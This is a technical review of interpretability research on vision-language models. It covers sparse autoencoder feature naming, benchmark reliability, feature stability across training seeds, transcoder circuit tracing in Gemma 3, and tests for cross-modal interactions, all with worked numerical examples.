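| Random direction | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's direction | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

The controls show that the steered names depend on the feature. Names from random directions get more than 70% of the hybrid's overlap score and 93% of its CLIP similarity, so small differences in those two scores mean little. The hybrid's lead in AUROC is better evidence. It also holds with heatmaps (0.838 for the hybrid and 0.791 for the top images, over the full set of features) and on InternVL3 (0.833 and 0.775). In a later layer of Gemma's encoder, steering alone has the highest overlap, at 0.204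 compared with 0.196 for the hybrid, although Ferrando and colleagues write that the hybrid is best on every measure.

The test for contextual bias used the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between steering and the top-image method. It counted how often another method gave an animal name to a feature that steering had named as background.

| Animal names among 300 Gemma features | Heatmaps | Inactive patches blacked out |
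|---|---|---|
| Top five images | 125 | 23 |
| Hybrid | 116 | 12 |

These features are a selected group, so the counts don't show how common the error is overall. Still, blacking out patches removed far more animal names than adding steering did. But top-image names had a lower AUROC with blacked-out patches (0.723) than with heatmaps (0.791).

A steered name and a top-image name may also describe different things. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) distinguish a feature's encoder direction, which determines what activates it, from its decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the model's vectors. For each type of direction, they measured the share of features where it matches a coherent group of words in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. The encoder share is high in early layers and almost disappears after the first third of the network, while the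 decoder share starts near zero and passes 50% in the last layer.

If visual features behave similarly, the correct name for what turns a feature on can differ from the correct name for what it does. The scores based on generated pictures test only what turns it on, which puts steering at a disadvantage. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more the two names agreed in meaning, the better the top-image name scored on most measures, which gives a practical reason to have both.

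### Tracing what drives a feature

Relevance maps for LXMERT trace an answer's score back to the input. Han and colleagues do this for a feature's activation at one patch. Their method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), passes relevance back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through CLIP's layers, assigning each input patch a share of it. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field. For the "Despair" feature, the map highlights the spilled pills.

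They tested these maps by starting with a blank image and inserting patches of the original picture in order of importance. If the map is right, the feature's activation should recover after only a few patches. For "Despair", inserting the pills and the face first should restore most of the activation, and inserting the floor first very little. Across CLIP's layers, CaFE's order restored activation much faster than ordering patches by how active the feature was at each one. Even for features that fire on the object they represent, CaFE did slightly better.

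That baseline is easy to beat because the patches where a feature fires don't directly show what causes it to fire. The test also evaluates the choice of patches, not the name a person gives them. Testing the name "Despair" would mean replacing the pills with spilled sweets, or the frown with a smile, and checking whether the feature stops firing.

Features like "Despair" also seem to be a minority. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by eye and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that drove them. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14%. With 100 features per layer, that figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, but it suggests that where a feature activates is usually a fair guide to what drives it, even in deep layers.

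### Comparing features with human annotations

Another way to avoid relying on a multimodal model's descriptions is to start from concepts that people have already marked in a set of images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They record only whether a feature is active on each image and compare that with the annotations using F1, which is 1 when the feature is active on exactly the images that have the concept.

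An autoencoder often splits one concept over several features, so they also match groups of features. Suppose birds 1 to 4 out of eight have a striped belly:

| Features | Active on birds | F1 for "striped belly" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.89 |

The procedure picks A, removes the birds that A accounts for, and looks for the feature that best matches birds 3 and 4. It adds B because B raises the combined score, and stops when adding another feature no longer raises the score.

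This works when each feature covers some of the birds with striped bellies, but not in Klotz and colleagues' own example, where one feature represents stripes and another represents bellies. If birds 1 to 4 have striped bellies, a stripe feature active on birds 1 to 6 and a belly feature active on birds 1 to 4, 7 and 8 each score 0.80. Together they are active on all eight birds, so the score falls to 0.67. To pick out the right four, the procedure would have to require both features to be active at once, and it has no such rule.

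A match can also come from a coincidence in the photographs, for example if birds with striped bellies mostly sit in reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one annotated property. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The researchers report that, of the scores they evaluated, only their matching score and a score for this switching reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

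Klotz and colleagues also found that larger autoencoders matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the edited images, as would be expected if some of the extra matches were due to chance. They recommend a moderate number of features. These tests don't count features whose meanings are clear but not on the annotators' list, so a low score does not show that an autoencoder is uninterpretable.

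### Predicting activations from a name

Language-model researchers often test a name by having a second model predict a feature's activations from the name alone. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted this test to images in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had LLaVA describe each square. They then gave a Gemma model the descriptions and activations for five of the feature's top images, and it proposed a concept. The model used that concept and the descriptions of ten other images, half of them random, to predict the activation in each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

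Shuffling the square descriptions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01 in one configuration, so the score depends on what the images show. The user study is much less conclusive. It covered two features, named "branches" and "water", and the model's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared this naming score with six other measures on 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset. The naming score did not correlate strongly with any of them, including the monosemanticity score and reconstruction quality. They conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that a vision autoencoder is interpretable.

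The weak correlations could partly reflect poorly trained autoencoders. In the simplest type, about half of all features were active at once, which is hardly sparse, and in the TopK type about a fifth were. The third type used fewer than 1% of its features at a time and achieved average naming scores of 0.28 to 0.43, better than the TopK type in every combination. But the disagreement between the naming score and the monosemanticity score is still a warning, because both are supposed to measure whether a feature has one clear meaning.

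### Whether trained features beat random ones

Good names are weak evidence for an autoencoder if random features get names almost as good. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on text-only models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted kinds. In the first, the decoder directions were fixed at random values. In the second, the encoder directions were fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

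| Score | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic names | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a property, such as sentiment, in a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are only partly random. A cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to rotate by about 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a meaningful direction can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The other two kinds also learn some of their weights. In every case the language model is trained, so its vectors already group related words, and even a random direction may respond to a recognisable group. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the current scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

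Their test with artificial data is more convincing. They generated vectors with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features on them. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task is solvable. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types between 7% and 9%, almost all of them the most common directions. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

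*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) cites a study of five models that control robots. In that study, Grant and colleagues found that averaging activations over token positions destroys information needed for action, even though reconstruction quality stays high. As a toy example, suppose the vector for a cup is $(2,0)$ and the vector for a plate is $(0,2)$. The average over the two positions is $(1,1)$ whether the cup is on the left or the right. An autoencoder could reconstruct that average perfectly, but the average would not indicate which way the robot should reach. Real tokens also carry some information about their position, so averaging need not lose everything. Still, a name based on averaged activations may describe the objects in a scene correctly but not their arrangement.

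The similar scores of trained and random features might also mean that the tests are too imprecise to tell them apart. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders in text-only models. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If the five scores have standard deviation $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

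| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of automatic names | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Finding a property in five features (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Finding a property in one feature (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Harming one classifier and sparing related ones, by removing 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the gap of 0.03 in name quality between trained and random features is probably real, although Chanin measured a different autoencoder. A single run of the last test in the table is almost useless, because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is nearly as large as the score itself. With 500 features removed, the same test gave worse scores as training went on. By that measure, an untrained autoencoder would be better than a trained one.

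Low noise also doesn't guarantee that a test can identify the better autoencoder. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the quality of automatic names was among the 27 that did not distinguish them. Comparisons between quite different designs were more consistent. These results give defenders of sparse autoencoders a partial reply to Korznikov and colleagues, because equal scores on insensitive tests don't show that two autoencoders are equally good. They also weaken any claim, based on a slightly higher score, that a new design gives more meaningful features.

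### Features that change from one training run to the next

Even a well-tested name describes a feature of one particular autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that many features from one run had no close counterpart in the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues similarly found that the most active features in SigLIP2 reappeared across runs, while the rare ones mostly didn't.

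If one autoencoder run has a feature for berries and another has separate features for red berries and for fruit on branches, all three names can be accurate. But "the model has a feature for berries" is then a claim about the autoencoder as well as the model, and the absence of a berry feature in one run is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent berries.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matching features from two runs have the same effect on the encoder's output. He paired features so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall, then removed a feature in one run and its partner in the other and compared how the output changed. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change, or a relative squared error of at most 0.25.

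Similar directions aren't enough to pass. At the layer where the removal happens, the squared error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how well the features' activations agree across patches, and $r$ compares their overall strength. With $c=0.95$, $\rho=0.9$ and $r=1$, the error is 0.29, which is above the limit although the directions are nearly identical. This layer error predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs.

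| Encoder and layer | Features active per patch | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

No pair passed when Li replaced the second autoencoder with one whose directions stayed random. This control shows that passing isn't trivial, but a pass was always unlikely, because a random direction almost never points close enough to a given feature. The control can't show that the features that pass have a clear meaning.

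Few of the failures can be explained by the second run splitting a feature into several parts, so that no single partner can replace it. When Li allowed a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345 in the first setting, from 1,057 to 1,104 in the second and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third.

The training may explain more of them. Each autoencoder learned from only 4,000 images, or at most about a million patch vectors, while Han and colleagues used half a billion patches. The settings with sparser autoencoders also had more passes, but they differed in other ways too. Training sparser autoencoders on more data might therefore give more stable features.

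Li also wanted to know whether features that pass keep the same name in another run, but he could name too few features with the object annotations he used to find out. Automatic naming would cover far more. Researchers could have the multimodal model name the two features in each matched pair separately, without showing it the pairing, and compare how often the names agree for pairs that pass, pairs that fail and random pairs.

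## Tracing a labelled circuit through Gemma 3

To explain how a model gets from a picture to an answer, researchers need to know, besides the names of individual features, which features activate which others and how much each one adds to the output. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues trace such chains of features through the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They call a simplified chain of named features a circuit.

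### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector at one point in the network, so it doesn't show what an MLP layer did to produce that vector. A transcoder receives the vector $x$ that enters the MLP and learns to reproduce what comes out:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad e(x)=\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)$$

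Here $z$ lists the feature activations, $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the imitation of the MLP's output, and $e(x)$ is the error.

Swapping every MLP for its transcoder gives a replacement model, whose answers can differ from the original's because errors accumulate across layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on text and tested a replacement for an 18-layer language model. Their best version predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. They picked prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text.

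To study one prompt, researchers add each layer's error back in. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt, because the errors were computed for it.

### The edges of an attribution graph

An attribution graph has a node for each input token, each active feature at a given layer and position, each error, and each likely output token. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

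$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\,J\,f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J$ describes how the layers in between carry a vector from one place to the other. To make this relationship linear, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had on the prompt. As *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, the TopK step causes no trouble once a feature is among the $k$ selected, because its activation then simply equals its input.

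An invented example graph has two features and one output. A "reddish disc" feature on an image token has an activation of 3 and writes the direction $(1, 2)$. An attention head passes a quarter of this to the last word of the prompt, where a "Mars" feature reads the direction $(0, 1)$. The weight between the two features is therefore $0.25\times2=0.5$.

| Source | Target | Activation | Weight | Edge |
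|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reddish disc" | "Mars" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Error | "Mars" feature | – | – | 0.5 |
| "Reddish disc" | Logit for "Mars" | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "Mars" feature | Logit for "Mars" | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Error | Logit for "Mars" | – | – | 0.4 |

The edges into the "Mars" feature add up to its activation, 2, and those into the output add up to its logit, 4. The disc contributes 2.85 to the logit: 0.6 directly and $1.5\times1.5=2.25$ through the "Mars" feature. The other 1.15 comes from the error, which can't be labelled.

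According to the graph, if a researcher sets the disc feature to zero, the "Mars" feature should fall to 0.5 and the logit to 1.15. The real model might behave differently, because its attention could shift or an inactive feature could switch on.

### Training on Gemma 3

Gemma-3-4B's language model has 34 layers and receives each picture as 256 image tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for every layer. In the main setting, each transcoder has 163,840 features, or 64 per dimension of the residual stream, and keeps only the 48 most active for any token.

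The training data consisted of 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens each, 144,000 ImageNet pictures with captions, and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers from a collection called the Cauldron. Most examples include a picture, but most of the tokens are text, because the passages contain about 295 million tokens and the pictures 55 million.

Yang and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's outputs. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average output scores 1. Transcoders trained on text and images have a lower FVU in every layer than those trained on text alone, with the largest gap in middle layers such as layer 15. Yang and colleagues suggest that images add constraints that make the model's representations easier to explain.

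That doesn't follow, because each set of transcoders was scored on its own kind of data. Image tokens may be easier to reconstruct than text, since many of the 256 tokens in an image show much the same thing. Scoring both sets on the same new images and passages would settle this.

Dead features, which hardly ever activate over a long stretch of training, make up a much larger share of the features in early layers such as layer 3 than in the middle of the network. Yang and colleagues expect the early layers to contain colours, patterns and other low-level content, but say they lack a good way to extract it. Layer 11 is also hard to interpret, which they attribute to its global attention mixing information from the whole sequence.

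Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained their own transcoders on the same model and report an average FVU of 0.049 in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. Their transcoders have a quarter as many features as the earlier set and were trained on different data, so the figure may not apply to that set.

### How people named and grouped the features

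Pruning usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features in a graph. To name a feature, Yang and colleagues looked at the inputs that activated it most strongly among 28,000 pictures and 10,000 text passages. Computing these activations for about 1,000 features took 20 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so they did it only for features in the graphs they were studying.

They also added 20 to 100 internet pictures related to the picture they were tracing. For a photograph of a sea otter, they added 30 more sea otter pictures and found the features much easier to interpret. The added pictures help to identify rare concepts, but they also make the expected name easier to find. A feature for wet fur would respond to many of the sea otter pictures, so it could be named "sea otter" by mistake.

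When a feature activates on a word, a person can read the word and its context. Activation on an image token is harder to interpret because the vision encoder has already mixed information from across the picture. The researchers therefore used attention rollout on the encoder's last layers, keeping only the most focused heads, to make a heatmap of the regions each image token draws on. They acknowledge that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. The maps also leave out the language model, where Gemma's image tokens keep attending to one another, so by layer 20 a token may hold information from regions its map doesn't highlight.

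People then put features with similar functions into groups, often called supernodes, and added up the edges between groups. The published circuits are diagrams of these groups.

### Mars, Earth and the space shuttle

For a picture of Mars, the graph leads from general planet features to more specific ones, and then to a feature that combines the word "Mars" with the planet's appearance. This last feature contributes most to the answer.

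Yang and colleagues tested the circuit with circuit patching, which copies a group of feature activations from one circuit into another. They gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and, separately, with a picture of Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the mid-layer features for Mars's appearance and switched on the corresponding Earth features. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth-related concepts.

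This is good evidence that the swapped features determine which planet the replacement model names. It's weaker evidence for the individual labels, because a group swap would work even if one of the "Mars" features responded to anything red. The swap also doesn't test the sizes of the edges. A stricter test would weaken only the general planet features and check whether the "Mars" feature's activation falls by about as much as the graph predicts.

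The same graph contains features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture shows neither. Yang and colleagues describe this as a visual association that doesn't depend on the meanings of words. The prompt can't have caused it, since image tokens never attend to the text after them. But the features belong to a language model that was trained on a lot of text about planets and spacecraft, so the association may still come from text. The features' labels could also be wrong. Photographs of shuttles often show a black sky, and a feature that responds to black skies would be active for Mars too.

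The Earth patch doesn't help decide between these explanations, because both planets could activate shuttle features. The researchers could show the model the words "space shuttle" with no image, then a planet on a white background, and see which activates the feature.

### One plus two in a picture

For a picture of an unfinished sum, such as 1 + 2, the lower layers contain a feature for numerals from 0 to 5. Other features respond to groups of three objects, or to charts with attention near the 3 on an axis. In the middle layers, Yang and colleagues found visual features for the numeral of the answer, "3", and concluded that the model does part of the calculation in visual form. In their appendix, they also describe features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers and suggest that these perform the addition in semantic form.

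Both could be true, but the graph doesn't show which features perform the addition. A "3" feature may take part in the calculation or only represent a result that other features computed. The researchers say these two roles are hard to distinguish. They describe no steering or patching results for the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues intervened on a text-only sum, $36+59$, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate features handle the last digit and the rough size of the sum. The new digit is less informative. It matches $9+9$, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that $6+6$ would suggest. A comparable test in Gemma would replace the features for the numeral 2 with those for 1 and check whether "2" features become active instead of the "3" features.

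### The hand with six fingers

Gemma answers 5 when shown a hand with six fingers and given the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The logit for 6 is no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph connects the image to features associated with the number 5, which connect to the answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the look of a hand activates "five" and that the model doesn't count the fingers.

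The paper's main text attributes the error to strong hand features and says that visual features for the digit 6 are suppressed. But the appendix says that the graph contains no feature for six, and suggests that the encoder may not represent the extra finger strongly enough.

The graph can't distinguish between these accounts because it includes only active features. It leaves out features that other features have switched off, as well as those that never received any input. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the method and suggest comparing pairs of inputs, studying the features that are active for at least one input in each pair. Here, a picture of six eggs would show whether Gemma has a feature for six objects, and the researchers could then measure what reaches that feature when the picture shows the hand.

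The paper reports no intervention for this case either. The simplest would be to suppress the feature for "hand together with five". If the answer then became 6, the count must already have been available. If it became some other digit, the appendix's explanation would be more likely.

### Where visual and semantic content meet

Yang and colleagues claim that features joining visual and semantic content appear only in the higher layers, from around layer 20. They base this on what people saw in a handful of graphs and don't count joint features by layer. In the appendix, they acknowledge an exception, the numeral feature in the addition case. Joint features may also be missing from the early layers because the transcoders there have the most dead features and are the hardest to interpret.

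Results from another model give the claim some support. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) kept a language model unchanged, fed it images through an adapter, and applied sparse autoencoders that had already learned the model's language features. The image vectors came to match the language features in the middle to later layers.

Both results can also be read another way. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens, as soon as they enter the network, resemble text vectors from its middle layers. If so, an image token for "clocks" could have word-like content at layer 3 but match no text feature until later layers, where the text vectors incorporate context.

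The evidence for a separate visual space is also ambiguous. The sea otter picture activated a feature for sea lions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to visual similarity. But the terms "sea otter" and "sea lion" are also similar in meaning, and even share a word. A better test would use two things that look alike but have little else in common, such as a lime and a tennis ball.

### How well the circuits describe Gemma itself

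*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* states in its abstract that steering and patching prove the circuits are causal, but Yang and colleagues ran these interventions on the replacement model. The graph describes that kind of model, so a successful patch confirms the graph but doesn't show that Gemma's own MLPs would respond the same way. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues made their changes in the original model. When they compared the original and replacement models, a change had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their text model had 18 layers, while Gemma has 34.

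The choice of transcoder also affects the graphs. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well as its own. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence in their graphs runs through features rather than errors. With 10 million features, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer design and 0.37 for the per-layer design that the Gemma study uses. In Gemma, the per-layer design often produced many near-duplicate visual features in one graph.

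A low FVU doesn't remove this concern. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well each transcoder reconstructs its layer from how well the whole replacement model predicts the original model's output. Yang and colleagues report only the layer-by-layer measure. They also judged the interventions by inspecting the outputs, and didn't report a success rate over many pictures or use random features as a control.

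Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attends where it does. In the invented graph, the word received a quarter of what the image token wrote, but the graph doesn't show why that share wasn't zero. If someone asks for the colour of the car on the left, the graph could show "red" passing from that car's tokens to the answer, but not how the model chose the left car over the right one, which is the harder part of the question. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs. A multimodal version would be especially useful because image information can reach the words only through attention.

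### Follow-up studies and automated labelling

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent rerun of the three cases. In the closest study, Damianos and colleagues used their transcoders to find the image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption. In the examples they show, removing these patches lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with a sparse autoencoder. They give no average over the whole dataset.

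They also paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with irrelevant pictures. Removing the highest-ranked patches had almost no effect, but the same should be true of any patches, since the answer doesn't depend on the picture. Their graphs for these questions are more informative because they contain few connections from the image to the answer.

The study casts doubt on how clear the features' meanings are. Only 4 of 40,960 features were active for a single distinct token, while about half were active for 21 to 100. Requiring each feature to match only one token is too strict, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy". But 45 features were active for all 2,413 tokens in the test, so no specific name can fit them.

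*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to image generators with joint attention. It reports that changing whole circuits achieved effects that steering single features did not. Its evaluation used blind labels, which would also be a simple way to improve the Mars test. Someone who didn't know which features had changed could sort the outputs into "Mars" and "Earth".

Drawing circuits by hand makes larger tests slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini describe the features of a text-only Gemma model and sort them into groups, for between 3 and 61 cents per graph. They tested this on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The procedure found a group for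 the intermediate place in 97 of the 100 questions. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer, and strengthening it raised the probability.

On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known steps, so the method might not have helped much with the picture of 1 + 2. It also describes each feature using text examples, so features on image tokens would need the kind of visual naming that Ferrando and colleagues tested. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the manual work in a different way, by grouping features based on how they respond to related prompts. For Gemma's image features, the equivalent would be a set of related pictures, such as hands with four, five and six fingers.

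Researchers who want to repeat the three cases may not have to train everything themselves. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents transcoders and cross-layer transcoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 3. If a second set of transcoders gave the same path from "hand" to "five", it would be less likely to be an artifact of one training run.

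## When one label cannot describe a fused representation

Most labels in the cases so far name a thing, such as Mars, a clock or an animal. A fused component can also respond to a relation between its inputs, which the name of a thing cannot describe. For example, it can respond to whether a sentence describes the picture beside it, which BLIP is trained to judge during pre-training.

### Two units with different kinds of meaning

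Suppose a text names a dog or a cat, an image shows a dog or a cat, and all four combinations are equally common. One unit fires when at least one of the two animals is a dog, and another fires when the text and the image match. For comparison, a third unit counts the dogs.

| Unit | Text dog, image dog | Text dog, image cat | Text cat, image dog | Text cat, image cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the dogs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
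| Either is a dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Text and image match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Labelling each modality separately amounts to giving every text a score, giving every image a score, and adding the two. A score of 1 for each dog describes the counting unit perfectly. For the "either" unit, the best sums are 1.25 when both the text and the image contain a dog, 0.75 when only one does, and 0.25 when neither does. Across the four cases, the unit's squared deviations from its mean add up to 0.75 and the squared errors of the best sums add up to 0.25, so the sums explain two thirds of the variance. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to the sums reproduces the unit exactly, so "dog in the text" and "dog in the image" are good labels for it.

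The match unit averages 0.5 for each text and each image, whether dog or cat, so the best sum of a text term and an image term is 0.5 for every pair. This sum explains none of the variance, and no cut-off on it can separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. The unit's meaning is a relation, "the text and the image show the same animal".

Some automatic naming methods would mislabel this unit. Its most activating images would include both dogs and cats, and so would its most activating texts. A model that described the two sets separately might label both "pets". The matching labels would suggest a multimodal "pets" feature, although the unit is inactive for half of all pairs of pets.

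### Removing the interactions from a model

The same calculation works for a whole model. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, look for the sum of a text score and an image score that comes closest to the model's outputs. Let $f_{ij}$ be the output for text $i$ with image $j$. The scores $\tau_i$ and $\phi_j$ should minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}(f_{ij}-\tau_i-\phi_j)^2$$

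Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\tau_i=\bar f_{i\cdot}-\bar\phi,\qquad \phi_j=\bar f_{\cdot j}-\bar\tau$$

Here $\bar f_{i\cdot}$ is the mean over all images for text $i$, $\bar f_{\cdot j}$ is the mean over all texts for image $j$, and $\bar\tau$ and $\bar\phi$ are the average scores. Averaging the first equation over all texts shows that $\bar\tau+\bar\phi$ equals the overall mean $\mu$. Adding the two equations then gives the additive projection:

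$$\hat f_{ij}=\bar f_{i\cdot}+\bar f_{\cdot j}-\mu$$

The squared error is convex, so this is its minimum. One equation in the paper adds the overall mean, but the algorithm and the proof subtract it. Adding it would make the match unit's projection 1.5 everywhere.

The method has to run the model on every text with every image, including pairs that never occurred together, so 500 examples need 250,000 outputs. The mismatched pairs are essential because if each text appeared only with its own image, a text score alone could reproduce any output.

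Hessel and Lee first checked the projection on tasks that require interactions. On artificial data where the label depends on the product of two inputs, it lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. It lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, a similar set. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% on VQA 2.0 and 18.1% on GQA.

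They then tried seven tasks that nobody had balanced to require both inputs. The table compares a linear model, which can only add text and image scores, with the best model that can use interactions. It reports AUC, F1 or accuracy, depending on the task.

| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | Same model, interactions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts, author's intent | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
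| Instagram posts, semiotic relation | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram posts, contextual relation | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Tweets, role of the image | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit posts, popularity | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Tweets, sentiment (about 600) | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Tweets, sentiment (about 4,000) | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Only the fourth task shows a clear loss. In the last row, the interactive model beats the linear one by 4.8 points and keeps 4.6 of them without any interaction between text and image. Those 4.6 points must come from combinations within the text or within the image.

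This undermines a common argument for fusion, which credits a model's joint layers when it outperforms a simpler model. The claim that LXMERT fuses its inputs also needs to specify a dataset. LXMERT depends heavily on interactions between text and image when answering questions about photographs, but a version of it performed just as well without them on the smaller set of tweets.

A model's outputs can be non-additive even when the projection leaves its accuracy unchanged. In Hessel and Lee's worked example, a model gives three real pairs the scores −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7, and the projection changes them to −0.8, 2.1 and 0.5. Every predicted label stays the same, but interactions account for about a third of the variance in the scores over all nine possible pairs.

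Researchers could apply the projection to the activation of a single head or feature. In LLaVA, image tokens that precede the question cannot depend on it, so the test would be informative only for features on the later text tokens. Pairing every text with every image would also be useful for studying the BLIP head whose function seems to change with the dataset, because its three datasets differ in both pictures and questions.

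### Shapley interactions

The projection describes a model over a whole dataset. For a single example, researchers more often use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide an output among the inputs. Each input receives its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Here is the calculation for a dog text with a dog image, averaging over dog and cat when an input is unknown.

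| Unit | Neither known | Text known | Image known | Both known | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is a dog | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| Text and image match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For both units, the Shapley values credit the text and the image equally, so a map built from them would highlight the same word and the same dog. The units differ in their interaction, which is the value with both inputs known, minus the two values with only one known, plus the value with neither. The interaction is negative for the first unit because a dog in one input makes a dog in the other unnecessary, and positive for the match unit because neither input is useful alone. In this example, the interaction equals what the additive projection leaves unexplained for that text-image pair.

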